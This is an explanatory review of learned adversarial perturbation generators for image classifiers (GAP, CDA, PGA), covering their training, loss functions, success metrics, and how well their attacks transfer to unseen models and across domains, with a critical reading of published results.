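# Learned perturbation generators and their transfer to unseen image classifiers

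## Perturbation generators and what it means for an attack to transfer

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "school bus". An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and for some years nearly every method of making such pictures needed a new round of computation for each one. A perturbation generator is a second neural network that the attacker trains once and can then use to turn any picture into an adversarial version in a single pass.

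To train a generator, the attacker needs full access to a classifier to train it against. Fooling that classifier is fairly easy and not much of a threat in itself, since few companies give outsiders full access to their models. The threat comes from transfer, because images that fool that classifier often fool others too, including ones the attacker has never had access to. The main question about generators is how well their attacks transfer, and why.

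### Logits, loss and the perturbation budget

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of its classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the classifier returns the most probable label, "cat".

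Cross-entropy is the usual measure of how wrong such an answer is. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. With z(x) for the logits of picture x and y for its correct label:

J(x, y) = −log softmax(z(x))_y

For the cat, the cross-entropy is 0.17. If an alteration changes the logits to 1, 4 and 1, the probability of "cat" drops to about 0.05, the cross-entropy rises to 3.1, and the label becomes "dog". Training adjusts the weights to lower J, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and alters the picture to raise it.

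Without a limit on the changes, the attack would be trivial, because the attacker could paste in a photo of a real dog. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most the attacker may change any pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255. A colour pixel has three such values, for red, green and blue. Budgets of 10 and 16 are the most common. Under a budget of 10, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 110 to 130.

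An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label. A targeted attack is much harder. It has to produce one particular wrong label, the target class t, so the attacker lowers J(x, t) instead of raising J(x, y).

The surrogate model is the one the attacker holds, with full access to its architecture, weights and gradients. The unseen model is the one under attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) states the usual rule, which allows the attacker no access to the unseen model's weights or gradients and no queries to it while making the attack. The ban on queries separates transfer attacks from query-based attacks, which repeatedly send images to a model and adjust them based on its outputs. Many papers call the unseen model the "victim" or the "target model", though the latter is easy to confuse with the target class. They also call a result on the surrogate "white-box" and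 a result on an unseen model "black-box".

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attribute transfer to classifiers learning similar decision boundaries around any given picture, so that a perturbation that crosses one classifier's boundary tends to cross the others'. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the amount of transfer varies greatly with the method of attack.

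### A perturbation, a pattern or a network

The oldest approach optimises a separate perturbation for each image. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard version, starts from a random point within the budget. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises J, and pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge:

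x_(k+1) = Π( x_k + α · sign(∇J(x_k, y)) )

Π denotes the projection step. A simpler version, I-FGSM, starts from the clean image. Both methods fool the surrogate very well but transfer rather poorly. Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which greedy steps reach a maximum of J that is specific to the surrogate.

Two modifications became standard baselines. MI-FGSM, from the same paper by Dong and colleagues, steadies the direction of each step by following a running sum of past gradients (momentum) rather than the latest gradient alone. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the diverse-input method (DIM). At each step, with a fixed probability, DIM randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing the gradient, so that the perturbation cannot depend on exact pixel positions.

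*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, February 2026) compares more than a hundred transfer attacks under uniform settings, with a budget of 16 and, for most attacks, a ResNet-50 surrogate. I-FGSM made ResNet-50 itself misclassify 99.6% of the attacked images, but the figure was only 36.5% on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 7.5% on ViT, a vision transformer with a very different design. Momentum raised the VGG-16 and ViT figures to 57.9% and 14.5%, and DIM, run on top of momentum, raised them to 71.0% and 27.5%. A single large gradient step did worse than I-FGSM on the surrogate (49.2%) but better on VGG-16 (54.6%), which fits the overfitting account. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that random resizing, long treated as helpful across the board, harms transfer when the surrogate is a robust model.

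At the other extreme, an attacker can look for one fixed pattern to add to every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns by going through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current pattern failed on an image, they computed the smallest extra change that would push that image over the classifier's boundary, added it to the pattern, and trimmed the result to fit the budget. At a budget of 10, the patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new images, depending on the network. The patterns also transferred between networks, and one computed on VGG-19 changed more than 53% of labels on each of the five others.

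A generator's output varies with the image, like a per-image perturbation, but its weights are the same for every image, like a universal pattern. In the table, G is the generator, θ is its weights, and P is the step that forces its output to stay within the perturbation budget.

| Attack | What the attacker optimises | Objective on the surrogate | Work for each new picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image | a perturbation δ for one picture x | maximise J(x + δ, y) over δ, with every value of δ between −ε and ε | the whole optimisation again |
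| Universal | one pattern v | find v between −ε and ε that changes the label of x + v for most pictures x | one addition |
| Generator | the weights θ | maximise the average of J(P(G_θ(x)), y) over all training pictures x, over θ | one pass through G |

The per-image and generator rows contain nearly the same formula, but the attacker optimizes a different variable in each. In the per-image row, there is no θ and the attacker solves for δ directly, so nothing carries over from one image to the next. In the generator row, the attacker optimizes the generator's weights θ, which then determine the perturbation for every image. On a given image, that perturbation may well be less effective against the surrogate than the one PGD would have found.

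Iterative attacks and generators also differ in when they compute gradients. In the benchmark, Wang and colleagues gave iterative attacks 10 gradient steps per picture when untargeted and 300 when targeted, and each step required a forward and backward pass through the surrogate. With a generator, the attacker does all the gradient computation in advance.

### How a generator is trained

The procedure has changed little since *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer et al., 2019) described it for the CDA attack, which also works with training pictures from unrelated domains. One round goes as follows.

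1. Draw a small batch of training pictures x.
2. Pass them through the generator. The output G(x) is a set of pictures of the same size, and at this point nothing holds them to the budget.
3. Project each output into the budget around its original. The result is the adversarial picture x'.
4. Pass x' through the surrogate to get its logits.
5. Compute the loss from those logits, for instance the cross-entropy J(x', y).
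6. Send the gradient of the loss back through the surrogate and the projection to the generator, and update the generator's weights. The surrogate's weights stay as they were.

The process then repeats with the next batch. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained for one pass over the roughly 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They used batches of 16, which gives about 75,000 updates.

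The surrogate in step 6 is frozen, so its weights do not change during training, but gradients still flow through it and carry information about which changes to x' would raise the loss. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), by contrast, two networks train against each other, and the second learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. Naseer and colleagues call their surrogate a "discriminator", a GAN term that can mislead here because the surrogate is an ordinary pretrained classifier.

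The training pictures do not need human labels either, because the surrogate's prediction on the clean picture can stand in for y. This matters when the pictures are paintings or comics, for which no ImageNet label would be right.

Step 3 uses this formula, which applies to every pixel value separately:

x' = clip( min( x + ε, max( G(x), x − ε ) ) )

For a pixel value of 120, a budget of 10 and a raw generator output of 187, the innermost operation compares 187 with the lower limit, 110, and keeps the larger, 187. The next compares 187 with the upper limit, 130, and keeps the smaller, 130. The outer clip confines values to the range from 0 to 255, so it leaves 130 unchanged. The result is x' = 130, and the pixel has changed by the full budget. A raw output of 40 would have given 110, and a raw output of 113 would have stayed at 113. The outer clip changes the result only near the ends of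 the scale. With x = 250 and a raw output of 300, for example, the first two operations give 260, which the clip reduces to 255. If the generator's last layer already confines its output to the valid range, the clip has no effect.

Once a value has hit the edge of the budget, small changes in the raw output don't affect x', so the gradient there is zero. Only the pixels still inside the budget therefore contribute to the generator's training at each step.

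Another way to enforce the limit, besides projection, is to scale the perturbation. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017), an earlier design, has the network output only the perturbation, then shrinks it by a single factor until its largest value fits the limit. If the raw perturbation is 40 at one pixel and 8 at another, and the limit is 10, scaling gives 10 and 2, while clipping would give 10 and 8. Scaling preserves the pattern's proportions but uses less of the allowed range than clipping does.

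The generator is usually an image-to-image network with three parts. A convolutional encoder shrinks the picture's height and width while increasing the number of channels. A stack of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its own input, then processes this coarser grid, where every position summarises a wide patch of the original. A decoder enlarges the result to the original size. The design comes from Justin Johnson and colleagues' 2016 work on style transfer, the task of redrawing a photograph in the manner of a given painting. Poursaeed and colleagues also tried a U-Net, which has shortcuts from encoder to decoder, but found the residual design better in most of their experiments. Naseer and colleagues also used the residual design, and Zhang and colleagues adopted it from them. Because the output is always the same size as the input, Zhang and colleagues could train on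 pictures 224 pixels wide and attack datasets whose pictures range from 32 to 448 pixels.

After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate. Making an adversarial example takes one pass through G and one projection, with no label or gradient.

### From Adversarial Transformation Networks to GAP

Style transfer supplied the idea as well as the architecture. There, researchers had first optimised each picture by gradient descent and later trained a network to approximate the result in one pass. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, pointed to that precedent and did the same for adversarial examples. They trained their generator to minimise a sum of two terms over the training pictures:

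β · L_X(G(x), x) + L_Y(f(G(x)), f(x))

Here f(x) is the surrogate's list of class probabilities. The first term penalises distance from the original picture. The second penalises distance between the surrogate's output on the altered picture and an edited copy of its output on the original. The edit moves the target class to the top and keeps the other classes in order. The weight β sets the relative importance of the two terms. The size of the perturbation had no fixed limit, so lowering β made more attacks succeed but damaged the pictures more visibly, and the results are not directly comparable with later ones at a fixed ε.

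The method worked on the surrogate, Inception ResNet v2, a leading ImageNet classifier at the time. Generators that redrew the whole image made it predict the target class on 57% to 92% of test images, depending on the architecture and the target. Generators that only added a perturbation produced nearly the same pattern for every image, so their outputs were effectively universal perturbations.

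Baluja and Fischer found poor transfer when they tested generators on small classifiers of handwritten digits. A generator that reached its target on 82.5% of images with the surrogate did so on only 7.7% to 28.9% with four other classifiers. The rate was 15.7% on one that had the surrogate's exact architecture and differed only in its random starting weights. Training a new generator against three classifiers at once helped, raising the rates on the two left out to 34.7% and 64.1%. These results are weak evidence about ImageNet, because the networks are tiny, the task is easy, and targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. They do show that a generator's attacks don't transfer automatically, and that it can overfit its surrogate just as I-FGSM does.

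Later in 2017, *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) applied generative models to universal patterns, and Poursaeed and colleagues published the method now known as GAP, which covered both universal and image-dependent perturbations. GAP brought in the hard budget. For untargeted attacks its generator minimises

−log H(k(x'), c)

where k(x') is the surrogate's list of probabilities for the altered picture, c is the correct class, and H is the cross-entropy between the two, the same quantity as J above. Minimising −log H means maximising H, so the extra logarithm may look redundant. It does change which pictures count, however. If the generator simply maximised H, the strongest pull would come from pictures on which the surrogate is already badly wrong. For a picture with H = 5, which the surrogate gives a probability under 1% of being what it is, the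 pull on the correct class's logit is about ten times that for a picture with H = 0.1, which it still labels correctly. Dividing by H, which is what the logarithm amounts to in the gradient, reverses the order, and the picture that still resists gets nearly five times the pull of the other. Poursaeed and colleagues do not argue for the loss in this way; they report that it gave good results. They found a second version about as good, in which the generator aims for the class that the surrogate considers least likely. For targeted attacks it minimises log H with the target class in place of c.

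At a budget of 10, GAP's image-dependent perturbations changed the surrogate's label on 80.8% of ImageNet validation pictures for VGG-16, 84.1% for VGG-19 and 98.3% for Inception-v3. The rate depended heavily on the budget, rising on VGG-16 from 66.9% at 7 to 88.5% at 13. In targeted attacks, Inception-v3 returned the chosen class for 89.1% of pictures, averaged over ten randomly chosen target classes. Producing a perturbation took 0.28 milliseconds on a graphics card of the time.

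These results were all measured on the surrogate. Poursaeed and colleagues reported transfer only for universal patterns, whose size they measured by the overall length of the perturbation instead of its largest value. A pattern from VGG-16 changed 89.6% of labels on its close relative VGG-19 and 52.2% on ResNet-152, while a pattern from ResNet-152 changed 31.9% on VGG-16. GAP established that a generator could be fast and effective within a strict budget, but left largely open whether its image-dependent perturbations would work on a model the generator had not trained against.

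### Counting successes

Papers on these attacks report at least four different quantities, and the same attack can look quite different under each.

- **Fooling rate**: the share of pictures whose predicted label changes after the attack. The correct label plays no part. This is the measure that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for universal patterns.
- **Error rate under attack**: the share of attacked pictures with a wrong label, including those that the model already got wrong. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues reports this, under the name "attack success rate".
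- **Accuracy after attack**: 100% minus the error rate under attack, so lower is better for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues use it.
- **Targeted success**: the share of attacked pictures to which the model gives the target class.

Ten invented pictures show how the first two come apart.

| Picture | Correct label | Before attack | After attack | Label changed? | Wrong after attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
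| 1 | cat | cat | fox | yes | yes |
| 2 | dog | dog | fox | yes | yes |
| 3 | bus | bus | van | yes | yes |
| 4 | owl | owl | hawk | yes | yes |
| 5 | cup | cup | bowl | yes | yes |
| 6 | car | car | car | no | no |
| 7 | pear | pear | pear | no | no |
| 8 | wolf | dog | dog | no | yes |
| 9 | lake | sea | sea | no | yes |
| 10 | boat | ship | boat | yes | no |

Six labels changed, so the fooling rate is 60%. Seven labels are wrong after the attack, so the error rate under attack is 70% and the accuracy is 30%. The error rate includes pictures 8 and 9, whose wrong labels the attack didn't change, and the fooling rate includes picture 10, whose label the attack corrected. If the attacker had been aiming for "fox", the targeted success rate would be 20%. Some papers, including that of Naseer and colleagues, also give the rise in the error rate, which is 40 percentage points here because three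 of the ten labels were wrong before the attack.

The gap between the fooling rate and the error rate closes under a strong attack, because nearly every label changes and ends up wrong. GAP's published figures are a 66.9% fooling rate and a 70.0% error rate on VGG-16 at a budget of 7, and 98.3% for both on Inception-v3 at a budget of 10.

The error rate can make a weak attack look stronger than it is, and attacks on unseen models are often weak. An attack that has no effect has a fooling rate of zero, but its error rate equals the model's error rate on clean pictures. For Inception ResNet v2 on ImageNet that was 19.9%, so an error rate of 25% on that model would mean that the attack had achieved very little. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on 5,000 pictures that every network in their study classified correctly before the attack. Any changed label was therefore wrong, which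 made the fooling rate equal to the error rate.

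## What "cross-domain" means: unrelated training images and unrelated surrogate models

Most tests of transfer make the attacker's task easier because the surrogate and the unseen model have usually been trained on the same ImageNet photographs and choose among the same 1,000 labels, so only their architectures differ. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) reports overlapping training data in nearly all of the 18 published attacks it examined. An attacker targeting a company's private classifier would probably know neither its training data nor its full list of labels. "Cross-domain" attacks are supposed to work without this knowledge, but researchers use the term for different situations, some much harder for the attacker than others.

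### Foreign images, foreign data, foreign labels

Suppose the unseen model is an ImageNet classifier. Three of the attacker's materials may be foreign to it:

- The generator's training images. The attacker may have only paintings to train on, for example, while the unseen model classifies photographs.
- The surrogate's training data. The only classifier the attacker holds may have learned from X-rays or satellite pictures.
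- The label set. The surrogate may choose between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", or have no labels at all.

Training the generator on unrelated images probably harms transfer the least. The generator gets all its gradients through the surrogate, so if the surrogate is an ImageNet classifier, the generator learns what disrupts ImageNet classifiers, even when it trains on paintings. A surrogate trained only on X-rays is a bigger problem, because the features that reveal pneumonia may have little in common with those that distinguish a bus from a van. Surrogates trained on different data usually have different label sets too, but the labels can also differ when the data is the same, as when two classifiers train on the same photographs and one names the object while the other names the place.

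Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark describes CDA only in terms of training images. The generator trains on a source domain such as paintings or cartoons, and its perturbations transfer to a target domain such as ImageNet. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, the original paper, uses a stricter definition, which its own most quoted result doesn't meet. In its "cross-domain black-box" setting, the attacker has no model trained on the unseen model's kind of data and doesn't know its labels.

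### Where the 99% comes from

At a perturbation budget of 10, Naseer and colleagues' generators trained on paintings or comics fool ImageNet classifiers at rates as high as about 99%. The surrogate in those experiments was itself an ImageNet classifier, so only the generator's training images came from another domain. For generators trained on medical images, the highest rate reported at that budget is 40.8%, although the abstract gives the 99% figure for all three kinds of images.

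Even with an ImageNet surrogate, 99% was not typical of unseen models. These are the fooling rates at a budget of 10 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, by the generator's training images:

| Surrogate | Unseen model | Paintings | Comics | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-16 | 98.9% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 87.0% | 88.9% | 95.4% |
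| ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | 85.9% | 88.8% | 93.3% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 47.9% | 58.2% | 52.6% |
| VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | 41.0% | 42.6% | 53.0% |

VGG-16 and VGG-19 are nearly the same network, with 16 and 19 layers, so the top two rows show about the easiest kind of transfer. Generators trained on the VGG networks reached only 41% to 58% against ResNet-152.

The choice of training images made much less difference. Replacing ImageNet photographs with paintings or comics lowered the attack's success rate by at most 12 percentage points, and comics did better than the photographs in three of the six pairings, though only once by more than a fraction of a point. The paintings and comics did this well with far fewer pictures, about 80,000 and 50,000 compared with 1.2 million in the ImageNet training set. The small difference also fits the idea that the generator learns mostly about the surrogate.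 In five examples that Naseer and colleagues illustrate, a generator trained on paintings against Inception-v3 caused photographs of a bee-eater, a cardoon, an impala, an anemone fish and a crane to all be misclassified as "jigsaw puzzle". This suggests that the content of the attacked picture matters little, in which case the content of the training pictures may not matter much either.

At a budget of 16, CDA reached fooling rates of about 99% on architectures different from the surrogate's. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, generators trained on paintings fooled Inception-v4 on 99.7% of pictures, Inception ResNet v2 on 99.8% and a 152-layer ResNet on 98.9%. Generators trained on ImageNet photographs had slightly lower rates, between 97.5% and 99.1%. The improvement on ResNets can't be attributed to the larger budget alone, because the surrogate, the version of ResNet and the test pictures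 (a set of 1,000) also changed.

Results on a different task also suggest that unfamiliar pictures are a smaller obstacle than an unfamiliar model. In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors that tell AI-made pictures from real ones. Their network, Tricker, redraws a synthetic picture in one pass so that a detector classifies it as real. They trained it on pictures from one image-making model and tested it on pictures from four others. Tricker usually still fooled the detector it had trained against, though one such detector, D³, detected 42.6% of the attacked BigGAN pictures. Unseen detectors were much harder to fool. Even when the pictures came from the training source, these detectors caught 68.0% of attacked pictures on average, compared with about 90% without an attack. Two per-image attacks lowered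 this figure further, to 45.8% and 51.1%. Transfer also depended on direction. When both the detector and the picture source were unfamiliar, GramNet detected only 6.2% of fakes altered by a Tricker trained against RINE, but a Tricker trained against GramNet had no effect on RINE. Tricker is penalized for the average size of its changes and has no fixed ε, so its results are not directly comparable with CDA's.

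### The relativistic loss

Naseer and colleagues credit much of CDA's success to its loss function. They adapted it from the relativistic GAN, in which the discriminator judges real and generated pictures relative to each other. CDA's version subtracts the surrogate's logits for the clean picture from its logits for the attacked picture, then takes the cross-entropy of the difference:

J_rel(x', x, y) = −log softmax( z(x') − z(x) )_y

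The generator is trained to maximize this loss. Unlike plain cross-entropy, the loss measures how far the correct class's score falls relative to the changes in the other scores.

The gradient shows what this does in training. Writing z' for the attacked logits and z for the clean ones, the loss expands to

J_rel = −(z'_y − z_y) + log Σ_k exp(z'_k − z_k)

The clean logits are constants here, because the surrogate is frozen and the generator has no influence on the clean picture. Differentiating with respect to an attacked logit z'_i, the first term gives −1 if i is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The second gives the softmax of the differences, called r. So

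∂J_rel/∂z'_i = r_i − [i = y], with r = softmax(z' − z)

where [i = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Plain cross-entropy has the same gradient, but with the ordinary probabilities p' = softmax(z') in place of r.

Suppose a surrogate with 1,000 classes gives a clean picture's correct class a probability of 0.99, and the generator hasn't yet changed the picture. Under plain cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct class's logit is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. Under the relativistic loss, all the differences are zero, so r is 1/1,000 for every class and the gradient is 0.001 − 1 = −0.999, about a hundred times as strong. Plain cross-entropy also pushes up mainly the wrong classes that already have high scores, whereas the relativistic loss starts by pushing up all 999 wrong classes equally.

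A real generator never starts from exactly the clean picture, because its random initial weights already produce some perturbation. But the calculation is roughly right for any picture whose logits have barely changed, and the attacker most needs to work on those pictures.

However, a stronger gradient is of limited use, because Naseer and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Multiplying the whole loss by a hundred would therefore change very little. The relative sizes of the gradients from different pictures in a batch can still matter. The table compares the size of the gradient on the correct logit for a picture that the attack hasn't yet affected and for one that already fools the classifier, with GAP's loss included for comparison.

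| Loss | Correct class still at 0.99 | Correct class down from 0.99 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| GAP's logarithm | 0.995 | 0.21 |
| Relativistic | 0.999 | about 1 |

Plain cross-entropy gives more weight to an image that already fools the classifier than to one that doesn't yet. GAP's logarithm reverses this imbalance, and the relativistic loss gives both images about the same weight.

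The paper instead gives a "sketch proof" that the relativistic gradient is always larger, but the proof is loose. It relies on e^(z'_y − z_y) being smaller than e^(z'_y), which requires a positive clean logit for the correct class. It also relies on the sum of e^(z'_k − z_k) over the wrong classes being larger than the sum of e^(z'_k), which requires their clean logits to be mostly negative. But the sign of a logit has no meaning, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. For example, a cat photograph might have clean logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", and attacked logits of 1, 4 and 1. The sum over the wrong classes is then 8.4 with the subtraction and 57.3 without it, whereas the proof requires the first to be larger. The relativistic gradient is still larger in magnitude here, at −0.994 against −0.955 without the subtraction.

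The argument can be repaired by comparing odds. Subtracting the clean logits multiplies the odds of each wrong class k relative to the correct class y by e^(z_y − z_k), which is above 1 whenever the surrogate scored y higher than k on the clean image. If the surrogate classified that image correctly, this holds for every wrong class, so r_y is smaller than p'_y and the relativistic gradient on the correct logit is larger.

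The repair doesn't cover pictures that the surrogate already misclassifies when clean. For these, the relativistic gradient isn't always larger in magnitude than the plain one, although Naseer and colleagues say it is. If the cat's clean logits are 1, 4 and 1, the plain gradient at the clean picture is −0.955 and the relativistic one is −0.667. This may not matter much in practice, because with unlabelled paintings the surrogate's own prediction serves as the correct label, so it is right by definition.

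The surrogate is frozen, so the loss can't change its confidence on clean pictures, though the paper also describes the loss as forcing the surrogate to stay confident on them. The clean logits are only a reference point. For the same reason, the clean-picture term that the authors add to the loss for targeted attacks is a constant and has no effect on the generator.

So does the loss help? In the main ablation, Naseer and colleagues trained generators on paintings against ResNet-152, once with each loss, and measured fooling rates on ImageNet:

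| Unseen model | Plain cross-entropy | Relativistic |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79.21% | 86.95% |
| VGG-19 | 78.96% | 85.88% |
| SqueezeNet | 69.32% | 77.81% |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.45% | 75.21% |

The relativistic loss adds a worthwhile 7 to 9 points over plain cross-entropy on all four models, but the comparison covers only one surrogate and one collection of pictures. Cross-entropy already fooled VGG-16 on 79% of photographs after training on paintings, so most of the transfer from unrelated images doesn't depend on the relativistic loss. The ablation also leaves out GAP's loss, which would have been a harder comparison. CDA beat GAP by 99.8% to 80.8% when both trained on ImageNet pictures and attacked their own surrogate, VGG-16, but the two attacks differ in more than their losses.

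The paper attributes the gain to the loss teaching the generator a "contrastive" signal that doesn't depend on the kind of picture. In an experiment that partly supports this, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 were trained from scratch on each of two 500-class halves of ImageNet, and attacks were tested for transfer to classes the surrogate had never learned. The relativistic loss again did better than plain cross-entropy. This shows that the advantage persists after a change of labels, but not where it comes from. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, complained that it didn't explain the fundamental reason for the benefit, and the complaint seems fair. The rebalancing between resisting and fooled pictures and the even push on all the wrong classes are both plausible reasons, but these experiments can't separate them.

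### A chest X-ray model as the surrogate

Naseer and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to their strict definition. Their surrogate was CheXNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. They trained generators against it on paintings, comics or about 10,000 X-rays, then attacked ImageNet classifiers. They also measured how many labels Gaussian noise changed at the same perturbation budget. This baseline is essential for weak attacks, because some pictures lie so close to a decision boundary that almost any disturbance changes their label. The table gives fooling rates.

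| Budget | Unseen model | Gaussian noise | X-rays | Paintings | Comics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | VGG-19 | 23.6% | 40.8% | 47.1% | 48.5% |
| 10 | ResNet-50 | 18.1% | 22.0% | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| 10 | DenseNet-121 | 17.1% | 20.5% | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| 16 | VGG-19 | 33.8% | 62.1% | 66.5% | 67.8% |
| 16 | ResNet-50 | 25.8% | 34.5% | 47.5% | 51.8% |
| 16 | DenseNet-121 | 23.3% | 31.8% | 44.5% | 50.4% |
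| 32 | VGG-19 | 61.1% | 88.1% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| 32 | ResNet-50 | 47.2% | 62.2% | 69.1% | 71.9% |
| 32 | DenseNet-121 | 39.9% | 59.5% | 63.8% | 71.9% |

At a budget of 10, the attack is far below 99%. Comics gave the best results, 25 points above noise on VGG-19 and about 15 points above it on the other two models. When the surrogate and the generator were both trained on X-rays, the advantage over noise on DenseNet-121 was only 3.5 points. DenseNet-121's accuracy was 67.6% under that attack and 70.3% under noise. Naseer and colleagues describe the X-ray results as much better than noise, which is true for VGG-19 but overstated for the other two models at this budget.

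The paper's conclusion reports success rates of about 88% and 72% for generators trained on X-rays and comics, but doesn't mention that these were measured at a perturbation budget of 32, twice the usual maximum. At that budget, noise alone changed 61% of VGG-19's labels. The attack still scored 25 to 32 points above noise, so its effect is real but much smaller than the success rates suggest.

The comparison with Gaussian noise may slightly overstate the attack's advantage. Gaussian values cluster around zero, so unless their spread is very wide, many pixels change by much less than the budget allows, whereas a trained generator can change nearly every pixel by the full budget. A stricter baseline would randomly change every pixel by the full budget, which would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the perturbation's pattern and how much from its size.

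CheXNet is also more closely related to ImageNet than its X-ray training suggests. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, replacing its last layer, and then training the whole network on X-rays. If the copy in the CDA experiments was trained this way, the surrogate probably kept some of the features it had learned from ImageNet. CheXNet also has the same architecture, DenseNet-121, as one of the unseen models. That model was still the hardest to fool, so these similarities can't have helped very much, but the experiment is not a clean test of a wholly unrelated surrogate.

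CheXNet's labels, at least, were unrelated to those of the target classifiers. The original CheXNet has a single output for pneumonia, and an extended version has 14 outputs for different diseases. The surrogate was presumably the 14-output version, because the softmax of a single score is always 1, which would make the relativistic loss useless.

More surprisingly, X-rays were generally the worst training pictures, even though they were the surrogate's own domain. Naseer and colleagues point out that X-rays have little texture, which ImageNet classifiers rely on heavily. The X-ray generators may also have done worse because they had far fewer updates, since training ran for ten passes over each collection and the X-ray collection was a fifth the size of the comics and an eighth the size of the paintings. Either way, an attacker whose only surrogate comes from an unrelated domain seems to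 do better with colourful, varied pictures than with pictures that match the surrogate.

### Surrogates with few labels or none

A cleaner test is to train the surrogate from scratch. Jalwana and colleagues collected about 2 million pictures from Flickr and Google searches for ImageNet's class names, then used some of them to train surrogates with 2, 14 or 25 classes. They trained generators based on GAP's design against these surrogates and attacked ready-made ImageNet classifiers. The generators turn random noise into patterns that work on many pictures, so the method is closer to universal perturbations than to CDA. The results are also reported as drops in accuracy, which are not the same as fooling rates.

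Attacks were stronger when the surrogates had more classes to tell apart. With three surrogates of different architectures, the unseen models' accuracy fell by an average of 33.6 points when the surrogates had two classes, 40.3 with 14 and 53.9 with 25. When Jalwana and colleagues replaced these surrogates with ImageNet classifiers, which shared both training data and labels with the unseen models, accuracy fell by 57.8 points, about 4 more than with 25 classes. This gap was larger with two different groups of four surrogates, at 10 and 14 points.

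This suggests that an attacker can manage without the right labels, though less effectively. However, the amount of training data changed along with the label set. Each class had about 1,000 pictures, so surrogates with 25 classes learned from more pictures than those with 14. The pictures were new but came from much the same domain as ImageNet, since they were ordinary photographs that the researchers had found by searching for ImageNet's class names.

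Jalwana and colleagues also reversed the experiment and used ImageNet surrogates to attack their own small classifiers. The average drop was 31.1 points for two-class models and 49.9 for 25-class models. They infer that two-class models are inherently more robust, but I am wary of that conclusion.

 A two-class model that guesses at random is still right half the time, so its accuracy has much less room to fall.

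In the "practical no-box" setting of *PGA*, a 2026 paper from the computer-vision conference CVPR, the attacker has a few thousand unlabelled pictures and no pretrained model of any kind. The attack, also called PGA, first trains a surrogate on those pictures by self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to tell pictures apart without labels. With so little data, such networks easily settle on useless solutions, so PGA makes the task harder in stages. It then trains a generator to disrupt the surrogate's intermediate features, since there are no class scores to attack. BIA, an earlier attack on unknown classification tasks, also targets features.

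The tests covered nine convolutional networks and five models of other designs, mostly vision transformers, all at a budget of 16. *PGA* retrained CDA and other generators under the same restrictions, using surrogates trained with SimSiam, a standard self-supervised method. The table gives average success rates.

| Training pictures | CDA, convolutional | PGA, convolutional | CDA, other designs | PGA, other designs |
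|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 paintings | 47.1% | 62.4% | 27.1% | 41.7% |
| 4,000 flower photographs | 45.9% | 64.4% | 25.9% | 43.7% |
| 2,000 ImageNet photographs | 46.6% | 67.6% | 27.8% | 42.5% |

With 4,000 ImageNet photographs, PGA's averages rose to 71.4% and 47.5%. Using paintings instead lowered its average on convolutional networks by only 9 points, even though both the surrogate and the generator had then been trained on nothing but paintings. Much of the improvement over older attacks came from the surrogate. When the researchers kept BIA's generator training and replaced only the SimSiam surrogate with PGA's, the average on convolutional networks rose from 54.2% to 65.4%.

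These comparisons have no noise baseline, but the results on DenseNet-121 are too high for noise to explain. After training on paintings, PGA succeeded on 76.4% of pictures and the retrained CDA on 56.8%, whereas Gaussian noise at the same budget changed 23.3% of labels in the 2019 experiments. CDA had a success rate of 44.5% when it was trained on paintings with CheXNet as its surrogate. The two studies differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but a small network that had seen only 4,000 unlabelled paintings may well have been a better surrogate than a medical classifier trained on about 100,000 X-rays. PGA was still much less successful on some models, such as the vision transformer Swin-B, where its success rate was 15.1% with paintings and 20.4% with flowers.

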